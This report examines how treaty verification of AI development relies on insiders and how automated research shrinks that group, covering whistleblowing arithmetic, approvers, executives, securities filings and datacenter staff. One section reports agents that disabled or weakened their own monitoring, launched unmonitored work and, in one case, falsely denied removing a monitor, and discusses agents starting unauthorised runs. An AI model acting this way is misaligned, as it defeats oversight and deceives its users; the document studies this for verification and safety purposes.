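# The people automated AI development still needs, and their use in monitoring a treaty

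## Why treaties rely on people, and what automated research changes

Treaty verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence in another's compliance, usually by detecting violations. Nuclear arms control involves checking warheads, reactors and enrichment plants. A treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would involve checking compute and training runs. Compute is the AI chips, and the running time on them, that companies use to train and run AI models. A training run is one continuous use of compute to create or improve a model. Such a treaty might cap the size of training runs, or forbid the wide release of a powerful model until someone has tested it for dangerous abilities.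 The verifier is the state or international body that does the checking. The inspected party is the state whose compliance is in question, together with its companies.

No AI treaty with this kind of verification exists. Scher and Thiergart had in mind a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, whose governments have only begun to talk and are far from terms that a verifier could check. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Voice of America reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also described an agreement to keep humans involved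 in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks contains it.

If such terms come, instruments could do much of the checking. A power meter in a datacenter gives a rough idea of how hard the chips are running, but very little information about what they are being used for, and none about a second datacenter the verifier doesn't know exists. People who work on the project know both of those things, and if it employs hundreds of them, any one could leak the information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases half of its proposed system on the fact that large groups find it hard to collude without somebody disclosing the secret, deliberately or by accident.

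### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, studied only large-scale compute use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. At that scale a verifier has two jobs. The first is to check the uses of compute that the inspected party has reported in a declaration, a formal statement to the verifier. The verifier checks whether the training happened as described and whether the resulting model had the properties that the treaty requires. The second job is to make sure that nothing large is missing from the declaration. An undeclared training run could take place on a declared cluster, a group of connected AI chips that the inspected party has told the verifier about, or on a hidden cluster, which it has kept secret.

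For these jobs they propose six layers, and they think that each one, if fully built, could verify compliance without the others. Three of the layers are technical. In the first, security features inside the chips could log traces of their activity for confidential analysis later. This would give the verifier the clearest view, but the verifier might have to trust chips from suppliers it has strong reason to distrust, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. In the next, devices outside the chips, vetted by both sides, would tap a random sample of the data passing between chips, and the verifier would check the sample for mismatches with the declared work. The strongest taps would require redesigning the hardware next to the chips.

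The remaining technical layer uses analog sensors, such as power meters, and works like an audit. The verifier first re-runs random segments of the declared training on chips it trusts, to check whether they reproduce the claimed results. It then uses the sensor readings to estimate how much computation the whole cluster has done, and subtracts the declared part. A large remainder suggests undeclared work. The estimate has wide error bars, and narrowing them could require a sensor for every chip, which means making and installing millions of devices.

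The personnel layers need much less equipment. A whistleblower programme lets insiders report violations and protects or rewards them for it. Interviews can catch people who don't want to report anything, because a group that has agreed on a lie may not tell it consistently. National intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications and break into networks without the inspected party's cooperation. There is good precedent for relying on them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies before finding them itself.

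These layers also protect the technical ones, because evading the technical layers increases the number of people who know about the violation. To cheat a monitoring system built into chips, a state needs people to find or design a flaw, tamper with the hardware, or slip an altered design into a factory. One expert who had worked in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chipmaker would by default know of a change to an existing design, since the change has to pass software-enforced approvals and several levels of signoff.

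How wide is that circle to begin with? Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers publicly list as contributors to three well-known models.

| Model | Developer | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 712 | 1,254 |

The numbers are rough. The GPT-4 numbers exclude Microsoft, OpenAI's partner on the model, and the three companies define "contributor" differently. The lists probably omit people who could report certain violations, such as datacenter builders and suppliers' staff. They also date from 2023 and 2024, before AI systems did much of the research.

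A little arithmetic shows why the size of the group matters so much. Suppose that N people know of a violation and that each of them, independently of the rest, reveals it with probability p. Then the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 1%, a group of 287 gives the verifier a 94% chance of hearing about the violation, while a group of 20 gives it 18%. For the smaller group to leak as reliably as the larger one, each member would need a 13% chance of talking. The 1% is invented, and independence is a generous assumption, because an inspected party would choose its 20 people for loyalty and then watch them. Not all 287 would know enough to matter, and most might have nothing to reveal if the work were compartmentalised, meaning divided so that each person knows only a part and cannot recognise the whole. Even so, the formula shows the verifier's problem,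 which is that each person must be much more likely to talk when the group is smaller.

That would be less worrying if the technical layers could soon take over, but they are the furthest from use. Scher and Thiergart judged whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective" because they have strong precedent and can test a range of claims, from development practices to chip production. The vast majority of the approaches they reviewed would need years of research first. Baker and colleagues are less confident. They class whistleblower programmes as ready to implement and interviews as relatively simple and precedented, but call the effectiveness of both unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. On either assessment, a treaty that states wanted at short notice would depend heavily on people, along with physical inspections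 of datacenters, which Scher and Thiergart think could begin at once.

Baker and colleagues warned that AI automation could reduce the number of people AI development needs, and so reduce the value of all the personnel layers. They expected some people to remain even if AI engineers became fully automatable: the organisation's leaders, the staff who build or maintain datacenters, and the overseers of AI systems in use, especially where the rules demand a lot of human oversight. As a substitute for the missing engineers in monitoring, they suggested that states could require automated AI engineers to be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. An inspected party could remove or omit this training, but that would require a human, who could disclose it.

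Scher and Thiergart considered a similar idea, AI systems that refuse to break international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for the systems of 2024, given a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Such refusals are therefore a weak foundation for a treaty about those more capable systems.

### How far automation has gone

In this report, automated AI research means AI research and engineering in which AI systems choose, write, run and interpret most experiments. A residual role is a job in AI development that people still hold once AI research is automated. Nobody publishes a count of residual roles. Companies and outside evaluators publish measurements of how much AI contributes, but these are not staffing figures.

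The most quoted figure is the share of code that AI writes. Claude, the family of AI models made by the US company Anthropic, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to an Anthropic securities filing that Infobae reported in October. After the May figure came out, a widely shared post misreported it as 80% of Anthropic's engineers having "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected the post, explaining that the figure measures code rather than people. An engineer who used to write a hundred lines a day and now directs Claude to write several thousand personally writes a tiny share of the code, but still works at the company, can log in to its systems and can see what it is building.

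That engineer now spends part of the day checking. The Decoder reported that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, and linked this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process can only help so much if the rest stays slow. If AI did 90% of a job instantly and people did the other 10% at their old pace, the whole job would go only ten times faster. A company in that position has a strong reason to automate review too. The same account describes one Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, with humans still choosing the direction. For a verifier, such a company is close to the group of 20 in the arithmetic above.

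A second measurement tries to measure who leads the work. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from about 1% six months earlier, and AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of it, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work on a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group. Claude leads a project when it does most of the work under human supervision, and Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of what it measured. Because this measurement also counts work rather than people, the 26% could rise to 90% while every supervisor kept their job, or stay the same while the company halved its research staff.

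According to the same story, about 30,000 AI agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic screened each of their actions in advance, more than a billion that month, and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. No human staff could read a billion actions, so the people who nominally supervise this work may see little besides summaries and alarms. A verifier's interviewers would have to bear that in mind.

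Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents these figures as a way for outsiders to follow how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes. Anthropic also plans to host embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

The nonprofit evaluator METR has instead estimated the pace of progress. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews with staff. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for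 most of the gain.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labour a doubling of the pace of AI progress implies. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, so if compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times given the uncertainties. Better methods take researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model called Cobb-Douglas, if these two inputs matter equally, the output of methods grows with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times needs 4 to 9 times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's guess to about 10 times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

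The estimate describes how much faster the existing researchers work, as if each lived through ten days of work for every day outside. Anthropic probably could not have achieved that gain by hiring any number of people. The estimate does not imply that nine researchers in ten are now surplus, and Cotra warns against even the milder reading that each researcher has become a team of ten. Whether to use such a gain to go faster or to employ fewer people is a separate decision, and a state that wanted to keep a project secret might well choose differently from a company in a race.

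METR's other November publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is about the length of tasks that public models can do. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original plot, the time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months. The November update adds much longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon, too, is a measure of tasks, and a researcher's job contains many tasks, including some that nobody can score automatically.

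The models are weaker at that sort of task. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction takes the same kind of judgement, because it can take months to learn whether the choice was right. But the gap is closing. The newest models rate as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were clearly below it.

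OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, gives a similar account. The company said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Others expect the change sooner. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

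None of these measurements shows how many people must know about a training run before it can start, which is the number a verifier would most like to have. Nor could a verifier count on getting it from developers on request. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on research automation as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR had Anthropic's cooperation but still could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it as information that could speed up other developers. A verifier acting for a rival state should expect more resistance.

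### Five reasons a job can outlast automation

People still do many jobs in AI development only because AI does them worse. That is a poor reason for a treaty meant to last to rely on those jobs, because the gap between human and AI judgement is narrowing quickly. Five other reasons for needing people do not depend on AI being less intelligent, but some would hold up much better than others if an inspected party tried to cheat.

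Physical work is the clearest example of what automated AI development still needs people to do. Someone has to pour the concrete, connect the power supply, install the chips and replace the ones that fail, and research software can't do any of this. Until robots can, a hidden cluster will need these workers as much as a declared one. They are less useful to a verifier than this suggests, because an electrician may know exactly how much power a building draws without knowing what its chips are doing.

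Other people are still needed because they have the legal authority to sign documents. Companies act in law through their officers, and a loan agreement, building permit or securities filing normally names a person who is responsible for it. Even if an AI system drafts every page, the signature creates a record and identifies someone to question about it. The need for a signature comes from domestic law, so a government can waive it for a project it wants to keep secret, and a state programme may have no loan or filing to sign.

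Even where the law would allow an automated process, the other party to a deal sometimes won't. A bank that lends billions for chips, or a utility that has to reserve a large part of its capacity for one customer, may insist on dealing with a person it can call and, if necessary, sue. These outside parties are useful to a verifier because they have their own records and interests, but only as long as they are independent of the inspected party. If the inspected party owns the bank and the utility, it can tell both to stop asking for a person.

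Of the reasons to keep people in AI development, a rule requiring them is the one states can create themselves. A treaty, a law or a company's own safety policy might say that a training run may not begin until a named person has approved it, or that people must oversee certain systems in use. Baker and colleagues had such rules in mind when they expected overseers to remain. A state willing to break the treaty's main rule would surely break this one too on a hidden cluster, but on a declared cluster the verifier can at least ask for the approver by name.

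The remaining reason to keep people involved is the owner's wish for control, which does not depend on law, lenders or treaties. Whoever pays for a training run wants it to serve their purposes, and has reason to be wary of letting a system they do not fully understand choose those purposes. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. A secret project would need such people too, because a violation helps a government only if someone in that government directs it. However, they would be few and carefully chosen. They might also know less than their position suggests. A minister or chief executive who keeps only the final decision could approve a forbidden training run based on a one-page summary written by an AI system.

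## Executives and the people who approve training runs

Approving the start of a large training run is the last of several decisions. Someone must first choose what the new model is for, give the project chips that other teams want, release the money and judge the dangers. In a large company, different people make these decisions. They know different things about the run and leave different records, and AI systems could take over some of the decisions much sooner than others.

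OpenAI is a good example because it has published who makes several of these decisions and because its leaders recently held back a training run. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward) on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs went ahead to test the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

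### From a goal to a launch

The chief executive and the heads of research choose the goal. They know what the model should be able to do, when they want it and which rival they hope to beat, though they may know little about how the training works. Evidence of their decision appears in strategy papers and board minutes, and sometimes in public. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement a company submits to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies the core business plan in the filing as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. An outsider can learn the company's general aim from this, but not the purpose of any particular run.

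An AI system could write such a strategy, perhaps better than the executives would. But the owners decide whether it may also adopt the strategy, and they have little reason to give up that power. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission.

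Next, someone divides the company's limited supply of chips among its projects. That person sees how much compute every large project uses and when, without necessarily knowing what each project is for. A forbidden training run on a declared cluster would need chips from this supply, so the person in charge of allocation would either know about the run or have been told a cover story. In the second case, the usage logs would show a large project that matched the cover story badly. AI could take over this step more easily than any other in the chain, because software already decides from minute to minute which job runs on which chips, and dividing chips between projects is a similar problem over months. People could still set the priorities in a few sentences and let a model work out the allocation. A verifier would then still have the logs, but there would be nobody to question about them.

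The finance chief and the board release the money. They know what the company will pay, to whom and when, but they may see nothing of the purpose beyond a budget line labeled "compute". They also decide very early. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute and has $131 billion on hand. A company with commitments like these may have paid for the chips, or promised to, long before a research team proposes a particular run. The run then needs no new money, and the accounts won't show when it began. A verifier can therefore learn from budget approvals how much compute a company will have, but not much about how it will be used. AI can prepare a budget, but banks and suppliers still want a person's signature.

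Judging the risk produces much better records. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of dangerous ability during development, OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards at that stage, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European Union rules, commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification.

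OpenAI went further in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those that engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another team member then writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply.

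The people who approve training runs know more about what a model can do than almost anyone else near the top of the company. They also leave a dated file describing the run, the objections to it and the answers to those objections. An AI system could write the whole file, including the objections. OpenAI expects its models to drive most of its security work soon.

The file goes to the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. OpenAI's head of safety is Saachi Jain, according to a statement the company gave for TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The statement disputed the Financial Times report behind that headline. 卜 reports that the senior leaders in charge of a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision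 on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The committee can also delay a model's release until the company has resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. People therefore make at least two decisions about a model, first whether to train it and later whether to release it.

The record of a final approval contains a name, a date and a yes or no. How much the approver knows depends entirely on how much of the file they read. An AI system could already make this decision, and a person makes it only because OpenAI's rules require one to.

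Some people also learn about a run after it has started. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. Under the September guidelines, training pauses automatically when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The staff on call have no part in choosing the run, but they know it exists and something about how the model behaves. Automated investigators handle the earlier stages, so the staff see only what those systems pass on.

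OpenAI designed all these steps for runs it is willing to acknowledge, and it has even announced when training stopped and started. In October it said it had resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced systems, with tighter security and no internet access (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). A secret project could skip the risk review, the dissent report and the vetoes, but their absence on a declared cluster would be informative. If a company normally writes a safety case for every large run, a verifier can look for a run that used thousands of chips for a month but has no safety case.

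A complete file wouldn't prove much either, because an approver applies the company's criteria, not the treaty's. In August OpenAI introduced new safety practices after finding that Astra, an unreleased model, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. The same week Anthropic concluded that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A verifier reading either company's file would learn how dangerous the company thought its models were, which might have no bearing on whether a run exceeded a treaty's size limit.

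### Which of them would stay

The most robust of the five reasons for keeping people is the need for physical work, which neither executives nor approvers do. Three of the other reasons apply to executives: the law requires a person's signature, banks and suppliers insist on dealing with a person, and owners want to keep control. Only the owners' wish for control is certain to still apply when the cluster is hidden, but it is enough to keep at least one person in charge who knows what the project is for.

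Approvers' jobs are less secure. The chief scientist's veto exists because OpenAI wrote it into its guidelines, and OpenAI could remove it. Leaders who don't trust their company's AI systems have their own reasons to want a second opinion from a person, but those reasons weaken as the systems improve. A law or treaty requiring a human approver would preserve the job on declared clusters, though perhaps not elsewhere.

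Executives are the more durable group, then, but a poor source for a verifier. Anyone who knows the real purpose of a forbidden run probably ordered it or was promoted by the person who did. There are also very few of them. Suppose only ten people know: a chief executive, a finance chief, three veto holders, the writer of the dissent report and four board members. If each had the 1% chance of talking assumed earlier, the verifier would have a chance of just under 10% of hearing about the violation. For the ten to be as likely to produce a leak as the 287 contributors to GPT-4, each would need a 25% chance of talking.

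That is a lot to expect of people with money and reputations in the project, though senior people do fall out. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. A lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder, later made some of the founders' private emails public. Nobody could have planned a verification system around either event, and a government running a secret project would suppress such disputes faster than a Californian company. A verifier should still track which executives leave a company and why.

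### Fewer people with more influence

There is a broader argument that automated research concentrates influence over AI among a few people. Skilled researchers are very expensive compared with AI systems, and once the systems are better at the work, people may also slow it down. A company that kept its researchers out of loyalty or caution would risk falling behind one that didn't, and its shareholders might object. This can happen without anyone wanting more power or dismissing anybody, because the company can leave people in their posts while the important work goes on without them.

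On this argument, senior research directors, executives and the government officials closest to the project would probably keep their roles longest, at least in name. Researchers and engineers would lose theirs, and outsiders would then lose the friends and professional contacts who tell them what a company is doing. Lawyers and account managers might stay, but they would have no colleagues left who could explain the work to them. Boards, investors, journalists and regulators would also learn less if AI systems kept the logs and wrote the incident reports.

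A company leader who wanted to give a model a hidden loyalty to that leader would today need many accomplices or a very good disguise, because dozens or hundreds of people have some view of a major release and several would see even a small change. If AI systems did the work, the leader might need no accomplices, and the same goes for violating a treaty. A small group is also easier to threaten, bribe or take over than a whole workforce. One advantage for a verifier is that an intelligence service could more easily work out whom to recruit as a source, but the inspected party can identify the same people and guard them.

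Automation could instead bring more people into oversight. When each worker becomes more productive, hiring another can be worth more, so a company might add staff for a while. A company or government could also use some of its cheap AI labour for scrutiny, auditing and even reporting wrongdoing, and hire people to direct those systems and decide what to do about the results. Leaders might want this for their own protection, since a chief executive with sole control of a powerful system is an obvious target for a rival or a government.

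So far there is some evidence for the counter-argument. After the 2026 incidents, OpenAI added human tasks around a training run. Someone has to write the dissent report, three leaders hold vetoes, and staff have to answer alerts within half an hour. But the hiring effect probably won't last in research, because ten times as many researchers don't produce ten times the progress, and AI systems can fill most of the extra posts. The oversight jobs will last only if companies and governments keep paying for them. That is reasonably likely for a company under public pressure after an accident, but unlikely for a project whose leaders intend to break a treaty.

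### Anthropic's filing of November 2026

Executives sometimes put what they know in writing, under conditions that discourage lying. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in the second amendment to its S-1 that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterward. On 2 November it added that it had already failed to notice one in time, and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November version it also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom that the threshold had been met.

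Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet this threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is for progress to become twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has observed without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of this speedup, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues.

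Anthropic met the threshold by the second route. A verifier trying to learn which roles still need people would have learned much more from the first, which is close to a statement that the company could do its research without researchers. In a published safety report dated the day before the amendment, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing its researchers.

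Even the second route left room for disagreement. The policy applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling, and the company reached its determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In August it had estimated the observed acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had read the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. These researchers had unusually good access and no obvious wish to deceive each other. If a treaty limited the pace of research in similar terms, even honest parties would often disagree about whether one of them had broken it.

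Under US securities law, a false statement like this carries more legal risk than one in a blog post. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company's chief executive, its senior finance and accounting officers and a majority of its directors to sign the registration statement. If the registration statement contains a materially false statement when it takes effect, or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, investors who bought the shares can sue the company, the people who signed and every director. Investors don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, though deliberate falsehood is also a crime. Officers and directors have a defence if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement, which gives them a strong reason to ask their staff for evidence before they sign.

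The liability also leads officers to ask questions before they sign. Those questions and the answers leave a file, and the lawyers and research staff who prepared it know what is in it. A verifier's interviewer could also compare the versions and ask a signatory what the company learned between 2 and 10 November.

There are several reasons not to expect too much from this. Liability is much weaker for forecasts than for facts. In Omnicare (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, although leaving out facts about its basis can make it misleading. As Zinner points out, Anthropic doesn't specify in the amendment which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, so there is little in the determination to disprove. Companies also have more to fear legally from hiding a risk than from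 overstating it, so a filing is a better source of admissions than of reassurance. A statement that the company had carried out no training run above a given size would be far easier to prove false, and a treaty could require a signed declaration to that effect, with similar personal liability.

The other problem is enforcement. Investors sue over money they have lost, so a foreign verifier can't rely on them to pursue a treaty violation that raised the share price. A state-owned laboratory has no such investors. Even in the United States, securities law has an exception for secret national security work. An agency head acting with presidential authority can direct a company in writing to depart from its normal duty to keep accurate books.

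### Many small runs instead of one large one

Everything so far assumes there is a large run to approve. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, it said that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". Suppose a treaty requires human approval for any run above 100 units of compute. A company could do ten runs of 90 units, each starting from the model saved by the previous one, and so put 900 units into one model without needing approval.

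The treaty could close this gap by counting all the compute that has gone into a model and its predecessors. Small experiments that produce better methods instead of better models would be harder to deal with. If those experiments made training three times as efficient, a permitted run of 90 units would achieve what used to take 270. The person who approved that run would be telling the truth about its size and might not know about the experiments.

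Agents make this more likely because they can start runs themselves. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers have tools to detect agents misusing large amounts of compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. It also suggests limiting the compute that experiments can use. The detection tools should, it says, be in place by the time a company would lose more by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. If Anthropic's staff are even roughly right that AI gives them about twelve times the labour, the company has already passed that point.

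They are concerned about an AI system acting against its developer, but this danger also affects treaty monitoring. A company could exceed a limit through thousands of small jobs that no person chose, added up or even noticed. If interviewers then questioned every executive and approver, every one of them could honestly deny it.

An approved safeguard can disappear without any human deciding to remove it, as OpenAI's disclosure of October 2026 shows. In two cases, agents doing ordinary engineering work weakened the monitoring that OpenAI uses to catch AI misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether the safeguards should stay, and took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent then falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI said this might be a benign kind of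 over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent launched new work with monitoring switched off. The company was still monitoring the agent, but not the new work. A person who had approved the original task believing OpenAI would monitor it would have given a verifier a false account in good faith. Asking the agent first wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the user did ask in one of the two cases.

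OpenAI responded mainly with more automation. It already required an automated reviewer for all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and it specifically instructed that reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for how every category of work is monitored, and to shut down automatically any work that falls short. These repairs are sensible, but they put another AI system between the people in charge and the events a verifier would want to ask about.

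### Approval without judgement

In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed as a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues note that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. In recommendations developed at a workshop with 20 participants, they say developers should fully understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and should not let AI systems assess the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

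Meeting that standard takes time, and approvers may have very little of it. If one in a hundred of the 30,000 agents at work at Anthropic in August asked to start a training run each day, the company would have to decide 300 requests a day. At five minutes each, that is 25 hours of work, or about three people's full-time job, and five minutes isn't long enough to understand a training run. The company could group the requests, approve small ones automatically or give approvers an AI-written summary with a recommendation. Any of these would keep the log complete but reduce the human role to clicking a button at most.

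Anthropic has told its investors that, as it uses Claude to speed up its work, it may lose sight of processes that become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control", according to a filing quoted by Zinner. Its safety policy includes a plan for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would record critical development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. If the company shared these records, a verifier would have better logs but still couldn't tell from them whether the person who approved a run had understood it.

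A verifier could test whether an approver is exercising judgement by checking how often they refuse, how long each decision takes and how many runs changed because of an objection. With the company's agreement, it could also insert a few deliberately flawed requests among the real ones and see whether anyone stops them, or ask the approver to explain a recent run without notes. An approver who has refused nothing in 5,000 requests, at an average of 20 seconds each, is not exercising judgement, whatever the log contains. A company that knew a verifier was checking these figures could produce a plausible number of refusals by having its agents submit requests that were meant to fail. It would be harder to fake good results on the flawed requests and the unprepared explanation, because they depend on what the approver understands.

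## Datacenter and power staff

The people who build, power and repair datacenters outnumber executives and approvers, and are usually less committed to the project. They can know where the chips are, how many there are and how much electricity they draw, but almost nothing about what the chips compute.

The Stargate datacenter in Abilene, Texas, is a useful example because companies, local officials and outside analysts have all published figures about it. Stargate is a $500 billion programme by OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build AI datacenters across the United States. At Abilene, the company Crusoe develops the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. All eight buildings were probably running by November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, with 824 megawatts (MW) for computing equipment and the computing power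 of about a million H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that cooling and other needs bring the planned total to about 1,200 MW.

### From site selection to operation

Local officials hear about a large site early. The Development Corporation of Abilene helped secure city and county tax abatements for Lancium, the company behind the wider campus. It then worked on changes to the agreements as the planned investment, floor area and number of jobs grew, according to the Texas Economic Development Council (2025). Officials who handle such an agreement know the project's planned size and whether it is growing.

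Grid planners may know even sooner. Epoch AI dates the site's first substation (200 MW) to 2022, two years before builders cleared land for the first two datacenter buildings. A planner could have known then that someone wanted a very large power supply there, though not that OpenAI would use it. Once a site is running, the utility's staff can also follow its load. A cluster equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU*. Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories have equally flat loads, so a verifier could use the utility's records to decide where to look but couldn't tell from them alone which sites hold AI clusters.

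Permit officials learn how large a data center will be. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists Building 3's code name (Project Plaid), address, start and completion dates, and cost of $292 million, and describes it as a data center of about 485,000 square feet. In a second entry, the department lists another $384 million to fit out the office and data hall of Building 4. Lockwood notes that officials also received an application in January 2025 for a 360.5 MW gas plant at the site. Epoch AI used filings like these to work out when each building would open.

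Construction takes by far the most people. Crusoe had over 1,000 workers at its Abilene site in January 2025 (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) and more than 5,600 a day later that year (Crusoe, *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center*, 2025). Oracle's figures for June 2026 are up to 9,000 workers on site and nearly 20 million hours of work (Souders, *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, 2026), which is equivalent to about 10,000 people working full-time for a year.

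Electricians are the most informative of these workers. Between 45% and 70% of the budget for building a datacenter goes to electrical subcontractors, according to union figures in The Texas Tribune. Electricians know how much power each hall can take and when it goes live. They would also know about hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, which Baker and colleagues think inspectors may have to search for.

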